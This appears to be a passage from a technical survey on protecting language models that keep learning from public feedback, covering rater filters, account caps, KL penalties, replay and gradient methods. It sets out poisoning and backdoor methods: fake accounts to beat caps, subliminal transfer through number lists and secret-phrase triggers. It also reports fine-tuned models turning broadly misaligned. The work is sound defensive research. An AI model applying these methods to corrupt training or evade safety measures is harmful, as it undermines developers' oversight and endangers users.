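Xu and colleagues removed users who disagreed too often with a checking model, then trained a reward model on what was left:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy at telling good messages from bad | Accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe |
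|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid workers' ratings | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid workers' ratings and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Paid workers' ratings, users' ratings and safety data sets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering user ratings helped much less than paying people for careful ratings, even though the paid workers supplied only about a quarter as many. Adding filtered user ratings to the paid ones improved overall accuracy slightly but made the reward model worse at recognising unsafe messages. Safety improved most when the researchers added data collected to improve it.

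The team then used the reward model from the table's last row to train a smaller version of the chatbot with 3 billion weights. According to that reward model, the share of good replies rose from 83.3% to 90.4%. But in the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers fixed this with a separate set of examples that taught the chatbot to change the subject in unsafe conversations but not in harmless ones. The share of safe replies in the hostile conversations then rose to 99.6%, with almost no loss of quality. In this case, explicit safety training did far more for safety than cleaning the ratings did.

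### Do filters work on newer language models?

Most recent tests concern careless raters, not hostile ones. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite research suggesting that 20% to 40% of the comparisons in modern preference data may be wrong or inconsistent. Their method estimates how reliable each rater is while it trains the language model. The confidence it places in a rating is

*w* = *p*η / (*p*η + (1 − *p*)(1 − η)).

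Here *p* is the probability, according to the model in training, that the rater's preferred answer is better, and η is the rater's reliability. If *p* is 0.3, the confidence in the rating is still 0.79 for a rater with a reliability of 0.9, but 0.3 for one with a reliability of 0.5. Each rater's reliability then becomes the average confidence in all their ratings, and the cycle repeats.

On two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, this method raised win rates in an automatic comparison of answers by up to 7 percentage points over standard training. The gain shows that the method can handle noise, but an attacker could exploit it in two ways. First, she can keep her reliability high by rating honestly on most subjects. Second, when confidence in a rating falls below 0.5, training pushes the model more toward the opposite preference than toward the one the rater gave. If hostile ratings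 dominate some rare subject, the model may come to favor the same answers, and it would then learn the reverse of what the few honest raters said.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related method that gives more weight to ratings on which several people agree. The method suits paid raters who all judge the same answers. On a public chatbot, each user normally rates an answer nobody else has seen, so agreement can't be measured.

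A developer can also use other models to find ratings that look wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training Llama-3-8B on four data sets. Only one improved the average quality score on all four. It used a committee of six public reward models and removed a comparison if most of them disagreed with the rater. On the safety data set, this raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing the same disputed labels instead of removing them lowered the score to 3.2, so reversal can apparently do real damage when the committee is unsure about a label.

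The committee has an advantage over the filters in SafetyMix because it was not trained on the attacker's ratings. But Hahm and colleagues found that outside reward models can spread a bias they don't share if the biased answers are otherwise better. Yeh and Li did not include attackers in their tests.

It is also hard to tell whether a filter has removed mistakes or merely unusual opinions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data has no correct answers against which to check a rater, and that raters really do differ. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters' verdicts may have been better, but the filter changed what the model would learn about harm even though there was no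 attack.

Poisoned ratings can be harder to find than careless ones. In the image-generation study *The Alignment Illusion*, detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Random flagging would have caught 5%. Given 100,000 ratings, 250 of them poisoned, such a detector would discard almost 5,000 honest ratings and miss at least 228 poisoned ones. These figures are for images, and there seem to be no published tests of rater filters against organised hostile users on a current chatbot.

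### Limiting what one account can teach

A cap limits every user's influence, so the developer does not have to identify the hostile ones. The simplest kind uses at most a fixed number of ratings from each account per training round. Another kind uses every rating but gives less weight to each one from a frequent rater, so that a person who rates a thousand answers counts no more than a person who rates five.

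Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned ratings. Without a cap on ratings per account, one user could supply them all, which is the danger *LLM Hypnosis* warned about. With a cap of five, she needs 50 accounts, and with a cap of one, she needs 250. She can probably manage either unless the developer is good at detecting fake accounts. Requiring a phone number or a paid subscription makes each account more expensive, but it also prevents some honest people from giving feedback.

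The cap helps more if the attack needs a share of the ratings instead of a fixed number. If a million users each contribute five ratings, an attacker who needs 2% of the total has to supply 100,000, which takes 20,000 accounts. Caps should therefore work better against attacks on common safety behaviour, where the share may matter, than against backdoors, where the number seems to matter.

A cap on each account's ratings also has to apply for as long as the learning lasts. If the cap resets with each update and the model is updated daily, an account limited to five ratings per update can contribute 150 in a month. A cap over a longer period would prevent this, provided that what the model learned in earlier updates doesn't build up faster than the cap allows.

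Caps do little to reduce the harm that ordinary feedback causes. If most people give a thumbs up to flattery, limiting each of them to five ratings does not change the majority. A cap can also remove useful information, since a doctor who corrects hundreds of medical answers would count no more than somebody who clicks five times without reading.

### What does it cost to make lying pointless?

Some users might lie without wanting to harm anyone. For instance, a user who prefers short answers might mark every long one as terrible to get her way. Economists call a voting rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by lying than by telling the truth. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether training on human feedback could have this property.

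In one mathematical model, *k* raters each compare pairs of answers. Every rater has a private scoring rule that adds up an answer's features, such as length or politeness, with different weights. The developer wants the AI model that pleases the raters most on average, while each rater wants the one that suits him or her best.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing training methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting his preferences. With one of the methods, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad, however much data the developer collects. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives him far more influence over the final model than his honest ratings would.

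They also prove that a training method that fully prevents raters from lying strategically achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the satisfaction that the best possible model would give, where *k* is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that is 1%. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. If it follows one rater, the other 99 may hate the result. If it chooses between two fixed options, everyone may dislike both.

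This is a statement about the worst case, and the researchers avoid it by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method then estimates every rater's weights and takes the median (the middle value) for each feature. Suppose five raters give politeness weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both the average and the median are 0.4. If the last rater instead claims 100, the average jumps to about 20, but the median remains 0.4. Because the estimated weights are uncertain, the method chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible median.

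The most a rater can gain by lying under this method shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(*d* / *n*),

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons from each rater. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

√(*d* / *k*) + *k*√(*d* / *n*),

leaving out constants and a factor for how well each rater's comparisons cover the relevant behaviour. More raters shrink the first term but increase the second, so each of them must also supply many more comparisons.

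A public chatbot is nearly the opposite case, with hundreds of millions of users who each rate a few of the answers they receive. A cap of five ratings per account would limit *n* to five and make the guarantee useless. The two protections therefore conflict unless the developer groups similar users and treats each group as one rater.

The theorem also assumes that every rater is a real person whose wishes deserve to count. An attacker can add raters by creating fake accounts, and the median protects against them only while honest raters are in the majority. On a subject that few people ask about, a handful of fake accounts could control the median.

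### When every example looks harmless

Most of the filters described so far remove ratings or users that stand out, so they can miss a lesson spread over many unremarkable examples. Suppose again that a model's most useful answers tend to leave out warnings. A reviewer who sees only one pair of answers has no reason to reject a user's choice of the more useful one. The developer could find the pattern by counting warnings in the chosen and rejected answers, but only if they thought to check for it.

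In some cases, a person could read every training example and find nothing to remove. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. The researcher discards any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name that animal as its favourite, although its training data never mentioned animals.

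In one series of tests on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, training on 10,000 such lists raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. A filter that looked for animals, or for anything harmful, would have passed every list. The likely explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and that adjusting the student's weights to imitate those numbers also shifts the student's preferences.

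The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also largely depended on giving the student the same system prompt in training and testing. Without that prompt, the wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect at all. This evidence suggests that subliminal learning is a bigger concern for small adaptations made for one customer than for full updates to weights that everyone shares. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not reveal how that service trains models.

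*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion using a modified version of the technique. It reports that the attack works whichever model produced the data and whichever model trains on it. The attack survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper also claims that developers could not filter out the poison even if they knew exactly how the attacker had inserted it. The two papers need not contradict each other, because Draganov and colleagues changed the method specifically to make it work in realistic settings.

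In both experiments, the attacker can supply complete training examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether ratings alone can pass on a hidden preference in this way. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also look inside the trained model and audit its behaviour, since inspecting the data did not stop their attack.

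## Can the update itself be limited?

Some hostile or careless lessons will get past any filter, so a developer also needs to restrict what training can do with the examples it receives. The aim is to learn as much as possible from the new data while keeping safety behaviour above a floor. If θ stands for the model's weights, the problem is to

minimise *L*(θ), subject to *S*(θ) ≥ *s*.

*L* is the model's error on the new data, *S* is a measure of safety (such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses), and *s* is the floor.

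Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, define the problem as keeping safety from falling more than a fixed amount below the original model's after each update in a series. They compare with the original because small losses would otherwise add up. To measure safety, they nudge the weights in 100 random directions and record how often the model then gives harmful answers. This is too slow to repeat at every training step, and it does not show which examples caused a drop in the score. It also gives no gradient, the list of numbers that determines which way training adjusts each weight.

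The safety floor needs protection even if nobody is attacking it. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Microsoft found in 2026 that very little training can be enough to undo safety behaviour. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems, after which it gave harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests. The figure was 46% when they used programming exercises instead, and only 6% with sentences from film reviews, so the loss depends heavily on what the model is learning.

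### What an average can hide

The most common limit is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved. For a given prompt, it is

*D* = Σ P(new) · log( P(new) / P(reference) ),

where the sum covers every possible answer. The logarithm is the same quantity *r* that KTO uses to learn from ratings, so *D* is the average of *r* over the new model's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then minimises *L* + β*D*, where a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

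The penalty limits every kind of change to some extent, including changes to tone, facts, skills and refusals, so it slows both wanted and unwanted learning. It also made training take 42% longer in the tests by Bach and colleagues.

Suppose the reference model refuses 99% of harmful prompts and the updated model refuses only 1%. If we sort answers into refusals and everything else, the divergence is

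0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.99) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5 nats.

The true figure is higher if the wording within either group has also changed, so 4.5 nats is the minimum. That is a very large shift on those prompts. But if only one prompt in a thousand is harmful and nothing else has changed, the average over all prompts is 0.0045 nats.

| Refusal rate after the update | Minimum KL divergence on harmful prompts | Average over all prompts |
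|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.0039 | 0.0000039 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.00014 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.0045 |

A harmless change can easily produce a larger average divergence than a harmful one. Suppose the reference model opens half its answers with a greeting and the new model opens 60% of them that way. The divergence is then about 0.02 nats on every prompt, more than four times the average from losing nearly all refusals. A limit tight enough to prevent that loss would also rule out the extra greetings and almost everything else the model could learn.

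Measuring the change on harmful prompts separately solves this part of the problem. If the developer allows a change of at most 0.005 nats on those prompts, the refusal rate can't fall below about 98%. Ordinary prompts can have a much looser limit, so the model can still learn the greetings.

The developer needs a good list of harmful prompts, though, and a rare kind of prompt barely affects the average even within that list. If one harmful prompt in a thousand includes the story about being a licensed security tester, and the model stops refusing all of those prompts, the average rises by only about 0.0045 nats. A separate limit for each kind of request would catch this, but only for the kinds the developer has thought of.

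If the developer compares each update with the version just before it, a limit of 0.005 nats on harmful prompts still lets the refusal rate fall from 99% to 1% in fewer than 30 updates. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, that would take less than a week. Comparing every update with the same fixed version prevents this, but it also holds back useful changes that have built up over months, so the developer eventually has to approve a new version to compare against.

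Bach and colleagues found that a KL penalty barely helped when they trained models on four harmless tasks in a row. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 33.5% of harmful requests with the penalty and 36.7% without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43.6% and 44.2%. Qwen3-4B's rate was slightly higher with the penalty. The worked example suggests this may be because a penalty that covers only the training prompts does nothing directly to preserve refusals if those prompts are all harmless.

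### A tighter limit for riskier data

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the penalty with the apparent danger of the training data. A critic, which is a separate program, gives the data a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

(1 − β) · *L* + β · *D*, where β = β(min) + (β(max) − β(min)) · *s*.

For example, with limits of 0.1 and 0.9, training on harmless data gives 90% of the weight to learning and 10% to staying close to the reference. Training on data with the highest risk score reverses these weights.

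They tried two kinds of critic. One is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations before the model starts writing. Given a randomly chosen pair of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, it ranks the harmful one as riskier more than 90% of the time. The other is a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which scores written answers from 1 to 5. It can consider more context than the classifier but requires more computation.

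The researchers tested the method on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In the harshest test, they fine-tuned each model on nothing but 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, going through the set 20 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, about 97% of attacks succeeded. A fixed constraint kept the success rate between 4% and 14%, and the adaptive penalty kept it between 2% and 9%, close to the models' original rates. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a constraint at all, at least when all the training prompts were harmful.

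The adaptive penalty made a bigger difference against a backdoor. Half of the 300 training examples showed the model refusing harmful requests, and the other half showed it giving harmful answers when the request contained a secret phrase. After ordinary training, the phrase worked 90% to 95% of the time on four of the five models. The fixed constraint reduced this to between 21% and 46%, and the adaptive penalty reduced it to between 4% and 18%. The fifth model hardly learned the backdoor even with ordinary training.

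A penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves the model's faults as well as its safety behaviour. In the same experiment, before training, the two Qwen models gave harmful answers to 17% and 19% of harmful requests that lacked the phrase. Ordinary training on the 150 refusals cut this to about 3% for both, but training with the adaptive penalty cut it only to between 12% and 13%.

The adaptive penalty worked less well in a third test, which used 100 examples that taught the models to see themselves as absolutely obedient. With the penalty, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 23% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3% before training. The critic may have had less to detect because these examples taught a general attitude instead of giving openly harmful answers.

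The method depends on its critic much as a filter depends on its classifier. If a hostile example looks harmless, the critic gives it a low score and the penalty weakens. Goel and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that the resulting loss grows at most in proportion to the critic's average error. Because this is also an average, a critic could have a low error and still consistently misjudge one unusual kind of request.

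### A floor with its own multiplier

A developer can also put the safety floor directly into the training objective. Let *F* be the rate at which the model fails on a set of harmful prompts, and *f* the highest rate the developer will accept. Training minimises

*L*(θ) + μ · (*F*(θ) − *f*),

and regularly adjusts the multiplier μ by the rule

μ ← max(0, μ + η · (*F*(θ) − *f*)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose *f* is 1% and η is 10. If the model fails on 3% of the prompts, μ rises by 0.2, and it keeps rising for as long as the failure rate stays above 1%. If the rate drops to 0.5%, μ falls by 0.05 and training can again give more weight to the new data.

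With a fixed weight, a large enough gain in approval can outweigh any loss of safety, as in the invented example of the flattering business advice. A multiplier keeps raising the penalty for further failures until the model meets the safety floor. Unlike a KL penalty, it also doesn't restrict the model's wording, so a model could learn to refuse more kindly or offer safer alternatives without moving any closer to the floor.

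This freedom has drawbacks. The developer has to generate and judge answers throughout training to count failures. A count has no gradient, so the training program needs a substitute, such as a safety score from another model, and that score may be open to reward hacking. The multiplier μ also reacts only after the failure rate has risen. If users' feedback directly contradicts the floor, μ may keep growing until the model learns little besides how to meet the floor.

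A model that refuses everything meets any minimum refusal rate, so the developer also needs a limit on over-refusal, measured on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. None of the four studies discussed here tests a constraint with its own multiplier, so the merits of using one in this setting remain largely theoretical.

### Mixing old refusals into new lessons

Fine-tuning erodes refusals partly because the new data contains no examples that call for refusal. Researchers in continual learning call this catastrophic forgetting, and a common remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into the new data.

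Alssum and colleagues compared several such remedies. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked suspicious. Then they fine-tuned it on a new task, using either clean data or data in which 10% of the examples were openly harmful questions and answers. The methods that used replay kept old safety examples equal in number to 5% of the new data, or 250 for the mathematics task.

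| Method | What it holds in place | Harmful answers, clean data | Harmful answers, 10% poisoned | Mathematics problems solved, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | Word scores on stored harmful prompts | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | Error on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
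| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | Activations on the new data | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | Not tested | 23.8% |

DER gave the best protection overall. For each stored prompt, it saves the score that the safe model gave to every possible next word, and training penalises the squared difference between the old scores and the new ones:

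*L* + λ · ‖new scores − stored scores‖².

These scores carry more information than the refusal itself because they also show how likely the safe model was to use other words. The penalty resembles a KL limit measured only on harmful prompts, the kind of limit needed in the worked example.

DER also remained effective as the share of poisoned data grew. At 30%, the model gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time. LwF looked just as good as DER at 10%, but its rate of harmful answers jumped to 55.6% at 20%, so a developer who tested it only at 10% would have missed the problem. LwF stores no safety examples. It tries to keep the model's activations on the new data close to those of the safe model, which apparently stops working when too much of that data is harmful.

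Replay needs few examples. Cutting the stored prompts from 250 to 50 raised the share of harmful answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%. On two other models, DER reduced that share from 83.7% to 7.1% (Mistral-7B) and from 78.8% to 4.0% (Gemma-2B).

The loss in ordinary ability was small but slightly larger than the paper suggests. The paper puts the loss under DER and A-GEM at less than 2 percentage points on every task, but its own results for mathematics show losses of 2.8 and 2.2 points.

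Over-refusal was a bigger problem. After training on the poisoned mathematics data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the extra safety data. They say the store contained only harmful prompts with refusals, although half of the original safety training had consisted of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Storing some of those too might reduce the problem.

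Replay mainly protects the behavior that the stored examples cover. In BlenderBot's case, safety examples that closely matched its most hostile conversations worked well, but the general safety data that Williams and colleagues added barely reduced manipulation. Stored examples of plain requests and refusals would do little about the security tester's story unless they included examples of it.

### Removing the part of a step that does harm

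A-GEM, the gradient projection method in the table, also stores safety examples, but it uses them only to check each training step. It computes one gradient from the new data and another from the stored examples. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the new gradient that would increase the error on the stored examples:

*g*(new) ← *g*(new) − ( *g*(new) · *g*(safe) / ‖*g*(safe)‖² ) · *g*(safe).

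In a model with only two weights, the new data might give the gradient (3, −1) and the safety examples (0, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives −2, and the negative sign means the gradients conflict. Dividing by 4, the squared length of the safety gradient, gives −0.5. The formula then adds half of (0, 2) to the new gradient, making it (3, 0). The model can still learn through the first weight, but the update no longer makes the harmful change to the second.

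Alssum and colleagues write that this formally ensures the error on the stored examples will not rise. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for extremely small steps, because a gradient describes the slope at a single point and real steps are long enough for the slope to change. It also doesn't cover harmful requests that are not among the stored examples.

On clean data, A-GEM kept harmful answers below 2% on all three tasks. With 10% poisoned data, the rates rose to 16.6% for mathematics, 15.0% for film reviews and 6.8% for programming. Alssum and colleagues point out that projection is known to struggle when two goals contradict each other, as harmful answers and refusals do. Projection also cannot restore safety the model has already lost. A-GEM can stop the next step from making things worse, whereas DER keeps pulling the model back toward its old scores.

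### Do some examples do more damage than others?

Bach and colleagues propose leaving out the examples that would change the model's weights most, as measured by the length of each example's gradient. In an initial test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in different ways. Harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with random examples and to 5.8% with medium gradients.

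The full method filters each batch of training data separately. From a batch of 32 examples, it first drops those on which the model's error is unusually high or low, which leaves about 22. It then trains only on the six whose gradients are closest to the median length. The method needs no safety examples, but training takes about 50% longer.

The researchers trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over the four stages.

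| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also reduced harmful answers, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still, with harmful answer rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0% on the three models, but it lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Capping the length of large gradients, a standard precaution in training, helped much less, bringing Qwen2.5-7B down to 31.2% at best. The direction of these gradients therefore seems to matter as well as their size.

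Bach and colleagues suggest that large gradients move a model back toward its state before safety training. After training on examples with large gradients, the models' outputs were closer to those of the original, untuned models. But the size of a gradient was only modestly linked to its direction, and the link appeared in different parts of the two models they examined.

The examples with the largest gradients had harmless content and mostly came from tasks with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, which clashed with the models' tendency to produce long ones. This raises doubts about how well the method would work against an attacker, since a harmful answer in the model's usual style might well have a medium gradient. If a user can only rate answers, any harmful answer she approves will be in that style, because the model wrote it. The experiments included no hostile data, so this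 remains untested.

The order of the tasks made a large difference. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in two other orders, the model trained with medium gradients gave harmful answers 1.0% and 0.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% in the original order. The developer of a service that learns from its users does not fully control what the model learns next, so a limit that worked for one order of tasks may not work for another.

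### Planning for feedback that is wrong

The methods above restrict what the model learns, but a developer can also assume that some of the feedback is wrong and train for the worst case. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) takes this approach with a model that keeps learning from comparisons between pairs of its own answers. For every pair, the recorded chance that people prefer one answer may be off by up to ρ. If the feedback favours an answer 70% of the time and ρ is 0.075, the true figure is between 62.5% and 77.5%.

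Finding the worst case among all possible errors sounds difficult, but the result is simple. The loss on a pair changes in a straight line as the preference changes, so the worst case always lies at one end of the range. The difference between the loss for "A is better" and the loss for "B is better" works out at β times the gap in *r* between the two answers. The worst-case loss is therefore

ordinary loss + ρβ · (average size of the gap in *r*).

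The gap measures how much the model's preference between two answers differs from the reference model's. Preparing for unreliable feedback therefore means penalizing the model for learning too much from it, and the penalty grows with ρ.

Li and colleagues ran a very small experiment without training a language model. Their learner had seven adjustable numbers and chose among 12 fixed answers to each prompt. They distorted the feedback to favour a superficial feature, such as redundancy, whenever it conflicted with quality. At an error of up to 0.075, their method reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under perfect feedback from 0.6923 to 0.6931.

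A learner that ignored all feedback and stayed at the reference would score ln 2, or about 0.6931, in both cases. The average gap in *r* also fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust learner had learned almost nothing. That was sensible here, since there was little to learn from perfect feedback, but the experiment does not show that the method can learn something useful and resist bad feedback at the same time.

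The assumption of a small, uniform error also fits ordinary bias better than poisoning. If an attacker supplies nearly all the ratings on a rare subject, the recorded preference there can be almost the opposite of what honest users would say. Covering that case would require a ρ so large that the model could learn very little on any subject. The theory rules out such a large value anyway, because every preference within the allowed range must stay strictly between 0% and 100%.

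### Hostile data and repeated updates

A service that keeps learning from the public faces hostile data and a long series of updates at the same time, but the four studies cover these conditions only separately.

| Study | Models | Hostile data | Updates in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Three, with 2 to 7 billion weights | Openly harmful answers, 10% to 30% of the data | One |
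| Goel and colleagues | Five, with 3 to 8 billion weights | Harmful answers, obedience training, a backdoor | One |
| Bach and colleagues | Three, with 4 to 8 billion weights | None | Four |
| Li and colleagues | A learner with seven adjustable numbers | Biased preferences within a fixed limit | One continuous run |

Even four updates is a short series, since Cursor could ship that many new versions of Composer in a day. A defence that lets the refusal rate fall by half a percentage point per update would look excellent after one update and poor after a hundred.

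The three studies that trained language models also used ready-made answers instead of ratings. An attacker with ordinary accounts has less control over the data than attackers had in these tests, but she can adapt to each release, which none of the tests covered.

Results for the same defence can differ greatly between studies. With Lisa, a method that also uses safety data during fine-tuning, 1.8% of answers were harmful when Alssum and colleagues poisoned 10% of the mathematics data. When Goel and colleagues used only harmful data, attacks against Lisa succeeded 63% to 69% of the time. The models and settings also differed, so the share of poisoned data may not explain the whole gap. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one test will hold under another attack, and has to check each new version before release whichever limit is in place. Other defences try to change what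 a model generalises from a bad example, which would help when the example can't be kept from changing the weights.

### A simple learner with a proven limit

For some much simpler systems, researchers can prove how far an attacker can get. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a program that watches network traffic for attacks. The program represents each piece of traffic as a point in space and tracks the centre of the points it has accepted. Any point further than a radius *r* from the centre triggers an alarm. Each accepted point moves the centre slightly, so that the program can adapt as normal traffic changes.

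An attacker can get a forbidden point accepted by dragging the centre toward it. The best strategy is to send points that lie just inside the radius *r*, in the direction of the target. If the program gives each new point a weight of 1/*n*, each of these points moves the centre by *r*/*n*. When *n* is 1,000, moving the centre by five radii takes 5,000 points.

A program that keeps all its past data is much harder for an attacker to move, because each new point counts for less than the last. If the program starts with 1,000 points, the same attack would take about 147,000 points. But the program also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the traffic.

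The attacker's position is much worse if she controls only a fraction ν of the traffic. After *i* points, the expected shift of the centre, measured in radii, is

(1 − *c*ᵢ) · ν / (1 − ν),

where *c*ᵢ starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0. However long she continues, the expected shift never exceeds ν / (1 − ν). With 5% of the traffic, that is about 0.05 radii, and to reach one full radius she needs half of all traffic.

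The shift is limited because honest points pull the centre back, and their pull grows with the shift. When the centre has moved by *D* radii, each attack point pushes it forward by 1/*n* radii and an average honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n*. If a fraction ν of the points are attack points, these effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the limit is *D* = ν/(1 − ν).

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, the data and the current centre, but cannot change or delete existing points. It also assumes that her share of the traffic never exceeds ν, that honest traffic keeps the same average, and that the program accepts all honest traffic. Later in their analysis, Kloft and Laskov replace the last assumption with a limit on how many false alarms the attack may cause. The bound applies to the expected shift, so the centre can move further by chance in a particular case.

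The argument does not apply to language models, mainly because honest data doesn't reliably undo an attack on them. All traffic to the detector acts on a single centre, so every honest point counteracts the attack. In a language model, a backdoor can survive because honest data rarely contains its trigger. Poisoned text making up 0.00016% of the training data was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. An attacker who controlled that share of the detector's traffic could shift its centre by less than two millionths of a radius.

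The detector also limits the influence of each point, because it rejects anything outside the radius. A developer can cap the size of each step in a language model's training, but nobody has shown how to turn such a cap into a limit on how many refusals the model loses. The relationship may be abrupt. In research that Bach and colleagues cite, random changes to a model's weights had little effect on its safety until they reached a certain size, and then safety collapsed almost at once. To guarantee a minimum level of safety, a developer would have to know that size for every direction in which training might move the weights.

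## Can a model be trained so that bad examples teach it less?

Other methods let a model train on bad examples but are meant to change what it learns from them. Researchers developed many of these methods in response to a discovery from early 2025 that training a model on bad examples about one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones.

### How a lesson in bad code spreads

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer contained a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not told about. When they asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because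 the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code also did not have it when users had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security course. The code alone therefore could not explain the effect, and the request also mattered because it determined whether the answer looked like a betrayal of the user.

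Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The effect was slightly stronger with subtly wrong advice than with absurd advice. Reinforcement learning also produced it when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though the model was given no bad answers to copy. Users' ratings are a similar signal, so they could in principle have the same effect, although these graders rewarded errors far more consistently than real users would.

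The effect of insecure code is much weaker in most open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on it, each with two random seeds, and only the two largest instruction-tuned models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became broadly misaligned both times. Bad advice affects smaller models too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after training on bad advice. After training on insecure code, the same model gave them only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The rate was slightly higher, at 4.5% to 8.0%, when the code came with the teaching excuse.

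The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Harmful answers are evidence that the assistant is malicious or reckless, so training on them makes the model more likely to play that character on any subject. To test this, the OpenAI researchers split GPT-4o's activations into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that had grown stronger after fine-tuning. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

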